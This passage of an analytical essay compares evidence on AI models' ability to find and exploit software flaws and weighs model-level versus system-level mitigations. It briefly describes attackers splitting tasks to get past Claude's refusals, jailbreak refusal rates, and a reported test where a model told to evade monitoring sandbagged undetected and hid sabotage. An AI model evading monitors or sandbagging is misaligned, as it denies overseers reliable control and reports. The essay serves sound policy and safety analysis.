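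The second comparison does involve finding flaws. Anthropic ran each model once from each of about 7,000 starting points in roughly 1,000 open-source projects, and graded the worst crash from each run on a five-level scale. Opus 4.6 and the smaller Sonnet 4.6 each caused about 250 to 275 crashes at the two mildest levels, while Mythos Preview caused 595. At the most severe level, where an attacker takes full control of what the program does next, the older models caused none and Mythos Preview caused ten. The models had equal numbers of runs but not equal spending, because Mythos Preview was more expensive.

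Anthropic sells its models, so it had a commercial reason to present this one as a leap. Outsiders could check little of the evidence at first, because more than 99% of the flaws had not been fixed and were therefore still secret. But Carlini and colleagues at Anthropic wrote that Opus 4.6 had also found serious flaws almost everywhere they looked, though it was much weaker at exploiting them.

### Small models and isolated code

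AISLE sells a rival system for finding and repairing flaws. Its founder, Stanislav Fort, tested whether much smaller models could recognise the flaws that Anthropic had publicised. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, he describes giving eight models only the FreeBSD function that contained one of these flaws. He told them that the function handles data from the network and that one of the lengths it uses comes from the incoming message. Each model got one request and no tools.

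All eight models found the flaw, including one that uses only 3.6 billion parameters at a time and costs $0.11 per million tokens. The OpenBSD flaw was much harder. Only GPT-OSS-120b, the larger of the gpt-oss models, recovered the full chain of reasoning, and another model labeled the code robust.

This experiment gave different models the same code and the same request. A person had already done the searching, and the remark about the length hinted at the missing check. Fort acknowledges that the results don't show that small models could find and exploit the flaw by themselves. The test can show that a task doesn't require Mythos Preview. But Fort's headline conclusion, that "the moat in AI cybersecurity is the system, not the model", needs other evidence, because the models were tested without a scaffold and the results can't show how much one adds.

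A reader then pointed out that one of the small models also reported a flaw in the repaired FreeBSD code. Fort responded by running six models three times on each version. They were right in all 18 runs on the flawed code, but in only 6 of 18 on the repaired code. Five of the six models raised at least one false alarm, and three did so every time. This is the check that Harding and Sharadin's account of capability calls for, and most of the models failed it. They weren't simply guessing, since they had described the original flaw in detail, but they couldn't reliably tell when it was gone. (Fort suspects that his prompt encouraged them to report something.)

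False alarms matter a lot for Fort's proposal to run cheap models over everything. Suppose a program has 10,000 functions, five of them flawed, and a model catches all five but wrongly flags 10% of the others. Somebody then has to pick out the five real flaws from about 1,000 false alarms. Fort agrees that something has to filter the output, and sees this as a reason to value the surrounding system.

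For some flaws, an ordinary tool can filter out false reports. Anthropic's scaffold runs the program with Address Sanitizer, which detects memory errors as they happen. Carlini and colleagues say that they sent Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, 112 reports from Opus 4.6 and that all of them were real. Much of that accuracy is due to the tool. It helps less with logic flaws, such as a login page that lets in the wrong person, because the program does nothing that the tool would detect as an error.

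### Whole files and single functions

Semgrep, which sells code-scanning software, ran the obvious next experiment. In Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* (2026), five models looked for the same two flaws, first in the whole file and then in the single function. Each model had eight attempts at each task. The models were Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek R1 and Qwen 3.6 Plus. These are the numbers of runs whose main finding was the right flaw with at least a partial explanation:

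| Flaw | Whole file | Single function |
|---|---|---|
| OpenBSD (at least two of the three parts of the explanation) | 1 of 40 | 28 of 40 |
| FreeBSD (some account of how the flaw works) | 2 of 40 | about 25 of 40 |

(The FreeBSD figure is approximate because Semgrep's text and tables disagree about DeepSeek's results. In at least one of the 28 OpenBSD runs, DeepSeek explained the flaw and then concluded that the code was safe.)

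The models stayed the same, so the large difference comes from how much code they had to search. No model reliably found either flaw when given the whole file. Opus 4.6 came closest on FreeBSD, where it named the right function in seven of eight runs, but only after reporting something else. Semgrep counts these as secondary findings. That is a fair way to score an automatic scanner, though a person who read past the first finding would still have seen the right answer.

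It is unclear how much help the models had. Semgrep says that its whole-file test follows Anthropic's method, but doesn't mention whether the models could run the program or open other files. A forum post, *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, says that the models ran in Claude Code with various tools. If so, the results are evidence that older models fail even with a scaffold like Anthropic's. If the models only read the text, the results are much weaker evidence of what they can do.

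Semgrep's test also had no Mythos Preview runs, and eight attempts is a small sample. A model that fails eight times in a row could still have a success rate of up to 31%, using the usual 95% upper confidence bound. Anthropic made about 1,000 runs on OpenBSD, although it spread them over many files.

### Splitting the file into chunks

Vidoc Security, another company that sells flaw-finding software, tested Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 in opencode, an open-source coding harness (*We Reproduced Anthropic's Mythos Findings With Public Models*). A person picked the file, and the model then planned how to split it into chunks. A separate agent examined each chunk and could open other files to check suspected flaws. The plan for the FreeBSD file had 42 chunks, and the flaw was in the thirtieth.

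Each model had three attempts at each case. Opus 4.6 found the flaws in FreeBSD, OpenBSD and the cryptography library Botan every time. GPT-5.4 found the FreeBSD and Botan flaws every time but never found the OpenBSD one. Both models only partly solved the other two of the five cases, in the video library FFmpeg and the cryptography library wolfSSL, so the title is too strong.

The most informative result is Opus 4.6's on OpenBSD, where it failed in all eight of Semgrep's whole-file runs and succeeded in all three of Vidoc's. If the two set-ups were equally good, the chance of all three successes coming from Vidoc's runs would be less than 1%. This is good evidence that chunking, or something else in Vidoc's workflow, brought out an ability that whole-file prompting missed. GPT-5.4 failed with the same workflow, so the model mattered too.

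Vidoc doesn't report how many false findings came from the other chunks, so its results are weak evidence about verification. It also didn't attempt to write exploits. Scanning a file cost less than $30, so 1,000 files would cost at most $30,000. That is not far from what Anthropic spent on OpenBSD, so searching a whole operating system with Opus 4.6 looks affordable, though Vidoc didn't try it.

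### Exploits from a known flaw

The clearest evidence about the model itself comes from tests that supply the flaw and require only an exploit. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) report two of these in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*. One is ExploitBench, the test of Chrome's JavaScript engine on which GPT-6 Astra later got full marks. It covers 41 flaws, and every model runs in the same harness with a limit of 300 turns. In this shared harness, Mythos Preview gained full control of the engine in 21 cases, and no other model did so in any. One other model succeeded in two cases when it ran in a proprietary scaffold, so the scaffold helped it only a little.

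ExploitGym is larger, with 898 flaws and a two-hour limit for each. Each model ran in its developer's harness, which prevents a clean comparison between companies, but both Anthropic models ran in Claude Code. Mythos Preview succeeded 157 times and Opus 4.6 15 times. The test switches off several standard defences, so these numbers overstate what either model could do to a well-protected computer.

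In both tests, Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 had the same harness and the same flaws, so the difference in their results must come mostly from the models. Anthropic ran its own models in both tests, which calls for some caution, although the ExploitBench researchers checked its results and transcripts. Two of Anthropic's commercial rivals in flaw-finding also accept the general point. Semgrep's *Mythos* identifies exploit generation as the biggest jump, and Fort doesn't claim that AISLE matches Mythos Preview in that area.

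The scaffold was still necessary, since a model has to run code to find out whether an exploit works. The user's security expertise may have mattered less. Carlini and colleagues write that Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked for an exploit in the evening and had a working one the next morning. But this is an anecdote from inside the company, and those engineers already had access to the model and the scaffold.

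### Attacks on undefended networks

The AI Security Institute (AISI), which sells no security products, tested whether Mythos Preview could combine many steps into one attack. Its report, *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, describes a simulated company network called The Last Ones. Gaining full control of it requires 32 steps, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos Preview succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and was the first model to do so. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6, the next best model, under the same compute limit.

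The network had no active defenders, and nothing happened when the model took actions that would normally set off an alarm. AISI therefore concluded only that the model could attack small, weakly defended networks once given access. Mythos Preview didn't finish a second network, Cooling Tower, which simulates industrial equipment. It got stuck in the ordinary office part, so the failure isn't good evidence that the model was bad at attacking industrial systems.

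In May, AISI tested a later version of the same model's weights. Shah (2026), in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*, quotes AISI's results, in which the model finished The Last Ones in 6 out of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 out of 10. The rise from 3 to 6 on The Last Ones could easily be luck, but no model had finished Cooling Tower before. According to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*, this was the version Anthropic gave its partners.

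Some arguments about "the model" were therefore about two different sets of weights. According to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), the common claim that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was just as good came partly from tests of the earlier checkpoint. The claim was roughly right for that checkpoint but wrong for the later one.

### Firefox and curl

The Firefox results don't show how much of the increase in bugs found came from Mythos Preview itself, because the harness changed along with the model. Opus 4.6 found 22 vulnerabilities in a two-week project and Mythos Preview later found 271, according to VPNCentral's *Claude Mythos helped Mozilla find 271 Firefox vulnerabilities ahead of Firefox 150*. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* explains that its engineers built their own harness after Anthropic sent them the first flaws in February.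 They began with Opus 4.6, which already found an impressive number of unknown flaws, and then ran the work on many machines at once. When Mythos Preview arrived, they put it into the finished pipeline.

Mozilla credits both better models and its own better methods, and says that a model upgrade improves every part of the pipeline. It had early access to Mythos Preview as a partner of Anthropic, but it doesn't sell flaw-finding software. Mozilla doesn't report how many flaws Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview each find in the same code with the same budget. Opus 4.6 also had the first chance at the easier flaws, which may have hidden some of Mythos Preview's advantage.

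Of the 271 flaws, Mozilla rated 180 as high severity, 80 as moderate and 11 as low. A high rating doesn't mean anybody had a working attack. Mozilla generally doesn't build exploits, and an attacker usually needs several flaws to get through Firefox's layers of defence. The model's gain over elite human researchers was in speed and quantity. The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos* also quotes Mozilla's statement that it had seen no bug such a researcher couldn't have found.

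The results for curl, a program that transfers data and runs on billions of devices, were very different. Daniel Stenberg (2026), its lead developer, received a report in May from somebody who had run Mythos Preview on the code for him. The report listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. His team accepted one, of low severity. Of the other four, three were false positives and one was an ordinary bug. Stenberg called the hype around the model "primarily marketing" and saw no evidence that it was better at finding flaws than earlier tools. He added that this was only one codebase and that the model might do better on others.

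Stenberg doesn't sell a scanner, so his verdict carries more weight than a competitor's. But his code was an unusually hard test. Over the previous eight to ten months, AI tools from AISLE, Zeropath and OpenAI had led to 200 to 300 fixes in curl, and as Stenberg notes, each round leaves fewer easy bugs for the next. A fairer comparison would run Mythos Preview and the earlier tools on a version of curl that predates those scans.

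The set-ups also differed. Mozilla's harness writes and runs test cases to check whether suspected flaws are real. According to the curl report, the system rechecked each finding by rereading the source code; the report mentions no test cases. This weaker check may partly explain why four of the five "confirmed" findings were wrong. Although the model had the same name in both cases, the results could have differed because of the code, the harness, the effort or all of these.

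AISLE has since argued, based on its results on curl and FreeBSD, that it finds flaws as well as Mythos Preview does. Fort reports in *"Mythos" at Home, and It's Called AISLE* that his company found three more FreeBSD flaws after Anthropic had searched the same system. The public record for an April release of OpenSSL, the encryption software behind much of the web, lists AISLE as a finder of five flaws. It also lists Anthropic for one of the five, which AISLE had reported 63 days earlier. In a later forum comment, Fort says AISLE also found six curl flaws that Mythos Preview had missed.

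Maintainers confirmed the FreeBSD and OpenSSL findings, and Fort says that AISLE relies on widely available models. So a good system can find serious unknown flaws in very well-tested software without Mythos Preview. The tallies are a poor measure of which system is better, because they don't show how much computing or expert time each company used, or how hard Anthropic looked at OpenSSL. Neither search of curl was exhaustive, since Mythos Preview found a flaw that AISLE's scans had missed, and AISLE then found six that Mythos Preview had missed.

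### Later comparisons

In June, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, reviewed the public evidence. It combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks, most of which test exploits, and estimated that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. It had no comparable benchmark for finding flaws, so it looked at 21 organisations, whose published high-severity and critical flaws were 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But spending on finding flaws had also risen sharply, partly because of Glasswing's credits, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same money. Epoch AI thinks Mythos Preview's advantage in finding flaws is mostly that it raises fewer false alarms and better judges which flaws matter.

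XBOW, a company that sells automated security testing, took more care than most to separate the model's effect from the harness's. XBOW (2026) tested Mythos Preview both inside Claude Code and as the engine of its own agents, because tools and instructions affect the outcome. SecurityWeek's *Mythos Proves Potent in Vulnerability Discovery, Less Convincing Elsewhere* summarises the model as strong at auditing source code but inconsistent at validating exploits. This is somewhat at odds with Epoch AI's view that the model is good at weeding out false alarms. Validating an exploit against a running website may be a different skill from confirming a memory error in source code, but we can't tell from the summary alone.

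In August, Semgrep returned to the question in *We benchmarked A LOT of models, here’s how they compare to Mythos* (2026), this time testing a different kind of flaw, in which a program fails to check whether a user is allowed to see the record they request. Mythos found 20 of 144 known flaws (13.9%), and 80% of its reports were correct. Claude Opus 5 found 38.2%, and the older Opus 4.7 found 23.5%. Fourteen of the seventeen configurations in the main ranking found more flaws than Mythos.

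This doesn't show that Mythos is the weaker model. Semgrep could run it only inside Anthropic's Claude Security harness, which looks for many kinds of flaw at once, while the other models got a standard prompt. Semgrep also scored Mythos by a different method and didn't specify which version it tested. The share of flaws that GPT-5.6 Sol found varied 6.5-fold across three harnesses, one of them Semgrep's own product. The gap between Opus 5 and Mythos is smaller, a factor of 2.75, so the harness alone could account for it.

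### The results by stage

Finding and using a flaw involves several stages, and most of the tests covered only one or two:

| Stage | Mythos Preview | Other models |
|---|---|---|
| Search: choose where to look in a whole program | Found the OpenBSD flaw in about 1,000 runs (Carlini and colleagues) | No matching OpenBSD search in these tests |
| Detection in a chosen file | No separate result | Whole file: 1 of 40 on OpenBSD, 2 of 40 on FreeBSD (Semgrep). In chunks: Opus 4.6 3 of 3 on both; GPT-5.4 0 of 3 on OpenBSD, 3 of 3 on FreeBSD (Vidoc Security) |
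| Detection in a chosen function | No separate result | OpenBSD: 1 of 8 models; FreeBSD: 8 of 8 (Fort) |
| Verification: tell real flaws from false ones | 1 of 5 "confirmed" curl vulnerabilities held up (Stenberg) | Right in 6 of 18 runs on repaired FreeBSD code (Fort) |
| Exploit, with the flaw supplied | 21 of 41 on ExploitBench, 157 of 898 on ExploitGym (Cheng and colleagues) | None of 41 in the same harness; Opus 4.6 15 of 898 (Cheng and colleagues) |

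The main disagreement mostly disappears when the results are sorted this way. AISLE's eight out of eight and Semgrep's near-total failure on FreeBSD came from different tests, because AISLE's models were shown one function and Semgrep's had to find it in a file. When Semgrep narrowed the code to the function, its models did much better too. Anthropic's claim of a leap and AISLE's claim that the ability was already widespread are also compatible if the first is about exploits and the second is about recognising a flaw in isolated code. The evidence supports both narrower claims. The model accounted for most of the difference in exploit writing, but older models could already do much of the detection once a person or a scaffold had narrowed the search.

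Semgrep's and Vidoc's results on the OpenBSD function conflict in a way that is harder to explain. GPT-5.4 gave two of the three parts of the explanation in six of Semgrep's eight runs but never found the flaw in Vidoc's three. If two parts were enough for Vidoc, and GPT-5.4 had a 75% chance each time, it would fail three times in a row less than 2% of the time. A rule requiring all three parts could explain those failures, but Opus 4.6 gave all three in only one of Semgrep's eight runs, and at that rate its success in all three of Vidoc's runs would also be very unlikely. No single scoring rule fits both models. Vidoc's workflow may have helped Opus 4.6 more than GPT-5.4, for example because Opus made better use of the other files, but with three runs per model this is only a guess.

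The larger open question is how much better Mythos Preview is at searching a whole program with a fixed budget. Anthropic's crash test suggests that it finds about twice as much as Opus 4.6 in the same number of runs, but Anthropic ran the test itself and didn't equalise the cost. The Firefox count is much more impressive than that result and the curl report is much less impressive, but neither had a control. To settle the question, somebody would have to test both models in each of two scaffolds, such as Anthropic's simple one and Mozilla's. Each combination would need the same budget, and the code must not have already been checked and fixed using AI tools. Mozilla is well placed to do this because its engineers say swapping models in their pipeline is trivial.

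## How does the location change the threat model and the mitigation plan?

The dispute over Claude Mythos Preview was also about mitigation. Anthropic limited access to the model through Project Glasswing, which makes sense if the dangerous ability is in the model. If Fort is right that the ability is in the surrounding system, attackers can build a good scaffold around a cheap model they already have, and holding back one model achieves much less.

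### Is safety a property of the model?

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI safety is not a model property*, argue that most questions about misuse cannot be answered by examining the model alone. The same output can be harmless or harmful depending on how someone uses it, and a person with bad intentions can leave the intended use out of the prompt. Their main example is phishing, in which an attacker sends emails that trick people into opening a malicious link or attachment. In their own small tests, language models wrote persuasive phishing emails tailored to particular people from public information. But such an email may contain only a close deadline and a request to click a link. Because the malicious part is on the page behind the link, which the model has no access to, the model could avoid writing phishing emails only by refusing to write emails at all.

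Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that defences against misuse should mostly sit outside the model, at the points where attackers use its output. Email scanners and lists of malicious web addresses work the same way whether a person or a model wrote the message. They would also change red teams' job. Because they think somebody can always misuse a model, they want red teams to find out what attackers can newly do with it and warn the defenders. They want outside groups to lead this work, because a developer that builds a powerful attack pipeline may discover a danger that it can't fix by changing its model.

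They allow a few exceptions, such as sexual images of children, which are harmful however they are used. They also listed intimate images made without consent, but withdrew that exception when a reader pointed out that a model can't tell whether the person in the image consented. They still think that refusing to generate any nudes is a worthwhile tradeoff for many developers, while refusing to write any emails is hard to justify. The correction changes their argument more than they acknowledge. The model lacks the necessary context for both nudes and emails, so the difference between them is how much harmless use a blanket refusal would prevent.

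Cullen O'Keefe (2024) replies in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* that it sometimes makes sense to intervene on the model and sometimes on the system or its deployment context, and that blanket statements excluding either are unhelpful. The two positions are closer than their titles suggest, because Narayanan and Kapoor mainly ask where anyone can judge safety, while O'Keefe asks where an intervention can improve it. For example, a company can make fertiliser harder to turn into explosives even if it can't promise that every bag is safe. Narayanan and Kapoor also say that aligning and red teaming models is not useless. They and O'Keefe still disagree about how often the model is the best place to act, and the answer depends on the case.

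### Phishing and exploit writing

Exploit writing fits Narayanan and Kapoor's argument less well than phishing does. A working browser exploit is recognisable as an attack from its contents. The model still has no information about whether the user has permission to attack the target, and a criminal and a security researcher may send identical requests. But few people outside security need an exploit, so refusing all exploit requests does far less damage than refusing all email requests. Suppose one email request in 10,000 is for phishing and one exploit request in 20 comes from an attacker. A blanket refusal would turn away 9,999 harmless requests for every phishing email it stopped, but only 19 for every malicious exploit.

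Refusals have limits here too. The GTG-1002 attackers got past Claude's refusals by dividing their work into tasks that each looked legitimate. Asking why a program crashes on a certain input is ordinary debugging, but it can also be the first half of writing an exploit. A model can therefore refuse the last step of an attack more easily than the earlier ones. O'Keefe's position fits that last step well, while Narayanan and Kapoor's fits phishing and much of the work that leads to an exploit.

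*Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) draws on traditional safety engineering. It calls work on a model's general abilities "upstream" safety and work on a product in its place of use "downstream" safety. Downstream analysis starts from a hazard, a situation that could lead to harm, such as a syringe pump delivering the wrong dose. Engineers trace the faults that could cause it and add controls. A humanoid robot needs different controls in different places. In a care home, it needs limits on how hard it can press against frail people, while in a factory the most important control may be a way to disable it before maintenance. By this standard, a capability threshold such as the ability to automate cyberattacks is not a hazard, because nobody can assess its risk or benefit outside an application.

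For phishing, the hazard might be an employee typing a password into a fake page. A company can block the page, or require a physical key as well as a password, and neither control depends on who wrote the email. For exploits, the hazard might be an unrepaired server that anyone on the internet can reach. This analysis is much more useful to the company that owns the server than to the model's developer, which has to decide on a release before it knows where people will use the model. McDermid and colleagues report that even an electric car motor is hard to analyse without knowing whether it will drive one wheel or a whole axle, and a general-purpose model has far more possible uses. That is a good reason to distrust a verdict that a model is safe. It also explains why developers fall back on testing capability, which they can measure in advance.

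The product sits between the model and the place of use. Wang, Knight and colleagues (2025), in *A Red Teaming Roadmap Towards System-Level Safety*, argue for testing products against their own safety rules, because a model that helps novelists and one that teaches children maths should refuse different things. They warn that a safe model can become dangerous when a developer connects it to tools such as a code runner or a payment service. They also want red teams to test the wider system, including user monitoring, which can supply some of the context that a single request lacks. For example, an email service can detect that a new account has sent the same urgent message to 5,000 strangers. A company that hosts a model can review hundreds of requests from one account and ban the user, which Narayanan and Kapoor also consider much easier than judging each request as it arrives.

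Account monitoring only works if the attacker uses somebody else's service. When attackers run an open-weight model on their own computer, no operator can watch them. Wang and colleagues think tests of such models should assume the attacker can fine-tune the safeguards away. Their position paper reports no experiments, so it doesn't show how many attackers monitoring would catch.

### One finding, four threat models

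Suppose a red team reports that an AI system can write working exploits for flaws that nobody has repaired. The report could lead to at least four different plans, depending on which part of the system the attacker would find hardest to replace:

| Location | Likely attacker | What they must obtain | Fitting mitigation | Cost if the location is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Anyone who can use the model without its safeguards, including a state that steals it | The weights, or an account that avoids the refusals | Restricted release, weight security, perhaps data filtering | Defenders lose a good tool while attackers run a similar scaffold on another model |
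| Scaffold and tools | A group that can build the software, or anyone once it is public | The software, and any model good enough to run it | Keep attack software private; limit the tools and permissions of hosted systems | A stronger model does the same work with a plain command line |
| User | A skilled criminal or researcher with an ordinary account | Expertise, time and an account | Vet users and monitor their accounts | Novices succeed too, and a plan built to catch a few experts misses them |
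| Access | An insider, an intruder already in the network, or the AI system itself | A network connection, a password or source code | Isolation, narrow permissions, approval of risky actions, repair of the target | The operator secures its own network, but attackers elsewhere supply their own access |

The best place to stop an attack may be different from where the capability is located. Email scanners can stop phishing even though the skill in writing the emails is in the model. Knowing the location helps defenders identify which safeguards an attacker can bypass. If ten cheap models would work equally well in the same scaffold, withholding one of them would hardly hinder an attacker.

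One system can also need different mitigation plans for different abilities. In the Mythos tests, the choice of model mattered most for exploit writing, which supports restricting that ability more tightly than flaw-finding.

### What each mitigation can do

Restricting a release limits who can send requests to a model, but it fails if somebody steals the weights, because a stolen copy runs without the developer's filters or monitoring. The developer therefore has to protect every copy, including checkpoints saved during training. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) lists stricter isolation and encrypted checkpoints among the measures for internal development. These measures matter most when the weights are hard to replace. A company whose advantage comes from a scaffold should worry at least as much about theft of the scaffold's code.

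Data filtering happens earlier still, before the model is trained. It worked for some narrow biological facts, but it is probably the weakest option for preventing exploit writing, which uses ordinary programming knowledge that developers want the model to have.

An operator can also control the tools and permissions of a hosted system. In November 2026, OpenAI introduced Daybreak Red Team, a service that looks for flaws in a customer's web applications. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s Daybreak brings AI agents to security testing and vulnerability fixes* (2026), the service runs in isolated environments, and a review step controls which applications and endpoints its agents can reach. These controls protect third parties if an agent strays or a customer exceeds their authority. They don't stop attackers who build their own scaffold around a different model.

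A test on a mock power plant shows why such limits matter. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* (2026) reports that the security company Dragos gave one of OpenAI's less restricted cyber models access to the plant's network and, according to Dragos's chief AI officer, "told it almost nothing". The model found two unknown flaws in engineering software that handles data from protective relays, the devices that cut the power when something goes wrong. The user seems to have contributed little except access to the network. Plant owners can't control how good such models become, but they can keep this software off any network an outsider might reach.

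Vetting users means checking who they are and whether they have permission to test their targets. This supplies the context that a model lacks when a researcher and a criminal send it the same request. Vetting is never complete, partly because skilled attackers are best able to pass for researchers. If a programme has 3,000 approved accounts, and each independently has a one-in-1,000 chance per year of falling into the wrong hands, there is a 95% chance that at least one will do so within a year. Programmes therefore also need monitoring and protection against stolen passwords. IT-Administrator's German report *OpenAI schickt GPT-6 Cyber auf Bug-Jagd* says that by default OpenAI accepts programmatic access to its most permissive tier only from approved network addresses.

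The remaining option is to defend the targets, mostly by finding and repairing flaws first. OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* gives an example from CERT Polska, a Polish team that responds to security incidents. Its researchers used OpenAI models to help identify six flaws in the software of MikroTik routers. MikroTik released fixes, and CERT Polska confirmed that they prevented attacks it had already observed. The same account mentions a European review of 27 software projects, in which maintainers confirmed 95% of the 88 possible flaws that they assessed. (The figure covers several companies' models, and reports that maintainers never assessed may have been worse.)

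An exploit for a repaired flaw is useless whether the ability to write it came from the model, the scaffold or the user. Defending targets is therefore the safest choice when a red team is unsure where the capability lies. But repairs are slow, many devices never receive them, and, as Narayanan and Kapoor concede, the burden falls on the rest of society rather than on the developer.

A calculation with invented figures shows how sure of the location a red team would need to be. Suppose that restricting a model would prevent 80% of attacks if the ability is in the model, but only 10% if a scaffold could supply it to other models. Suppose also that spending the same money on repairs would prevent 40% either way. If p is the probability that the ability is in the model, restriction prevents 10 + 70p per cent of attacks on average, which exceeds 40% only when p is above about 43%. A developer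 can usually do both, but a red team that can't show that p is clearly above or below such a threshold has given the developer little reason to prefer one plan.

### The release of GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI combined most of these measures when it released Astra in September 2026. It planned for two routes to severe harm, which were malicious people using the model and the model itself taking unauthorised actions. Guarding against the first requires control over users and requests, while guarding against the second requires control over what the model is inclined to do and what it can reach.

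OpenAI tried to limit misuse by giving users different levels of access. Fortune (2026) reports that Astra went first to a limited set of enterprise customers, including some in the Daybreak cybersecurity programme, and that the version for ordinary paying users would refuse "advanced cybersecurity tasks". OpenAI first opened the advanced cyber uses to a small group of testers and planned to widen access through Daybreak Blue.

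The tiers had taken shape in August, with the previous generation of models. According to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026), Daybreak Blue offered GPT-5.6 Sol without its system-level cyber guardrails, and Daybreak Red offered GPT-5.6-Cyber for validating exploits and more advanced research. SiliconANGLE describes Blue as the starting point for most defenders, who could use it to scan their code for flaws, check whether patches worked and analyse malware. The tiers make detection widely available and reserve much of the exploit work for a smaller group, which roughly matches the evidence from Mythos Preview.

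To keep ordinary users from getting exploits, OpenAI trained Astra to refuse, added classifiers that look for cyber abuse, and reviews activity afterwards so that it can act against abusive accounts. It also trained Astra to refuse a wider range of requests from accounts OpenAI considers high risk. In OpenAI's tests of cyber jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

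How much protection the next layer adds depends on whether it fails on the same requests as the layer before it. If a classifier independently caught 90% of what got past Astra's refusals, only 0.85% of the test requests would succeed. If the same jailbreaks worked against both, the figure would stay close to 8.5%. Safety engineers call the second case a common cause failure, and McDermid and colleagues suggest using the idea to judge AI guardrails. Wang and colleagues recommend testing safeguards separately as well as together. They also warn against relying too heavily on such percentages, which depend on the attacks the red team happened to try. One reliable jailbreak among a hundred attempts would count as a 1% failure rate, although an attacker who knew it could use it every time.

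The two kinds of restriction are in different places, and removing one may leave the other. IT-Administrator reports that Astra with Daybreak Blue access refused every task in RemoteExploitBench, a test of attacks on known flaws in applications such as GitLab. GPT-6 Cyber, a version of Astra that OpenAI trained further for security work and released to selected Red customers in November, solved 95%. Because Astra refused every task, its score of zero doesn't measure its skill. Yet OpenAI's September results for Astra on exploits in Chrome's JavaScript engine also came from Blue access, so the tier didn't make it refuse all exploit work. The type of task may explain the difference, or OpenAI may have changed the safeguards in between.

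GPT-6 Cyber seems to be more capable as well as more willing. Help Net Security reports OpenAI's claim that it outperforms Astra on most cyber tasks, including those Astra did not refuse. IT-Administrator reports that, with the same research set-up, it wrote more than five times as many working Linux exploits as GPT-5.6 Sol. This is good evidence that much of the difference came from the model itself, although OpenAI designed the set-up and ran the comparison. Red customers therefore get a stronger model, whose weights OpenAI has to protect separately from Astra's.

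OpenAI monitors Astra's reasoning and tool use for unauthorised actions and can stop a task automatically. In ChatGPT and Codex, the user may have to review an action before the task continues, while a task run through the programming interface stops. But OpenAI's safety overview reports that when testers told Astra to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform without being detected and sometimes hid acts of sabotage. These tests don't show that Astra would evade monitoring without being told to. Unlike monitoring, blocking a network connection works even when nobody can interpret the model's reasoning.

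OpenAI based a test on the Hugging Face incident, placing easily attacked services next to the real target. Without extra safety instructions, GPT-6 Cyber left those services alone in 99.93% of cases, compared with 94.49% for GPT-5.6-Cyber. That reduces violations from about 551 to about 7 per 10,000 tasks. Customers run such models at a scale where the lower rate could still mean frequent violations, so the operator should also isolate the system.

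Defenders bear much of the burden of this plan. OpenAI expected Astra's safeguards to cause more friction at launch than it ultimately wants, and warned that they might interrupt legitimate work, including work unrelated to security. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* reports that some security researchers complain that the limits on Daybreak Blue put them at a disadvantage against attackers who use open-weight models with the guardrails removed. This disadvantage is the drawback in the first row of the table, and it grows as open-weight models improve.

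OpenAI has tried to make its restrictions less of an obstacle to defenders by widening access. In September, it committed $1 billion to subsidised access, training and support for people who protect essential services, according to its *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders*. It also lets approved partners build Blue or Red access into their own security products. Both measures give more defenders a useful tool, but they create more accounts that an attacker could steal, and OpenAI may find a partner's customers harder to check than its own. IT-Administrator reports that OpenAI doesn't aim to block every harmful request, because that would obstruct legitimate security work.

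### How much time does a restriction buy?

In July 2026, AISI estimated that two leading open-weight models trailed the frontier by 4 to 7 months on cyber tasks. If the same lag applied from Astra's release on 3 September, an open-weight model with similar cyber skills would appear between early January and early April 2027. After that, attackers could run that model on their own hardware, and Astra's refusals would provide much less protection.

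The extrapolation is rough because AISI made its estimate before Astra came out, and an unusually large advance might take longer to match. But rivals may shorten the lag through distillation, training a model on the outputs of a better one. IT-Administrator reports that OpenAI sees groups attempting this with its models. Restricting access to the most capable version should slow them down, because they need its outputs.

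The location of the ability also affects the lag before attackers have it. If the ability depends mostly on the weights, attackers have to wait until somebody trains a comparable open model. If a better scaffold could bring out the same ability in an existing open model, they may have to wait only for that scaffold, and a lag estimated from tests with one simple scaffold could be much too long. Testers could check this by giving the open models the best scaffold available and measuring how much of the gap remains.

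How defenders use the time matters as much as how long they have. Suppose they repair half of the remaining serious flaws every two months. After four months 25% would be left, and after seven months about 9%. If each halving takes six months instead, 63% would be left after four months and 45% after seven. The restriction helps far more in the first case, but it could slow repairs towards the second rate if it keeps good tools from defenders. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) addresses this problem by arguing for getting the models to trusted defenders before attackers can use similar abilities at scale.

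Narayanan and Kapoor would count only the risk that a release adds to what already exists, which they call marginal risk. In 2024, they reported that open models added little risk in automated vulnerability detection, because of the tools and defences already available. That judgement predates models like Astra, and it concerned finding flaws rather than exploiting them. Their method is still useful, and it implies that a restriction on Astra should have a review date, or a condition such as an open-weight model matching Astra's results on the same tests. Once that happens, keeping Astra from defenders hinders them and has little benefit.

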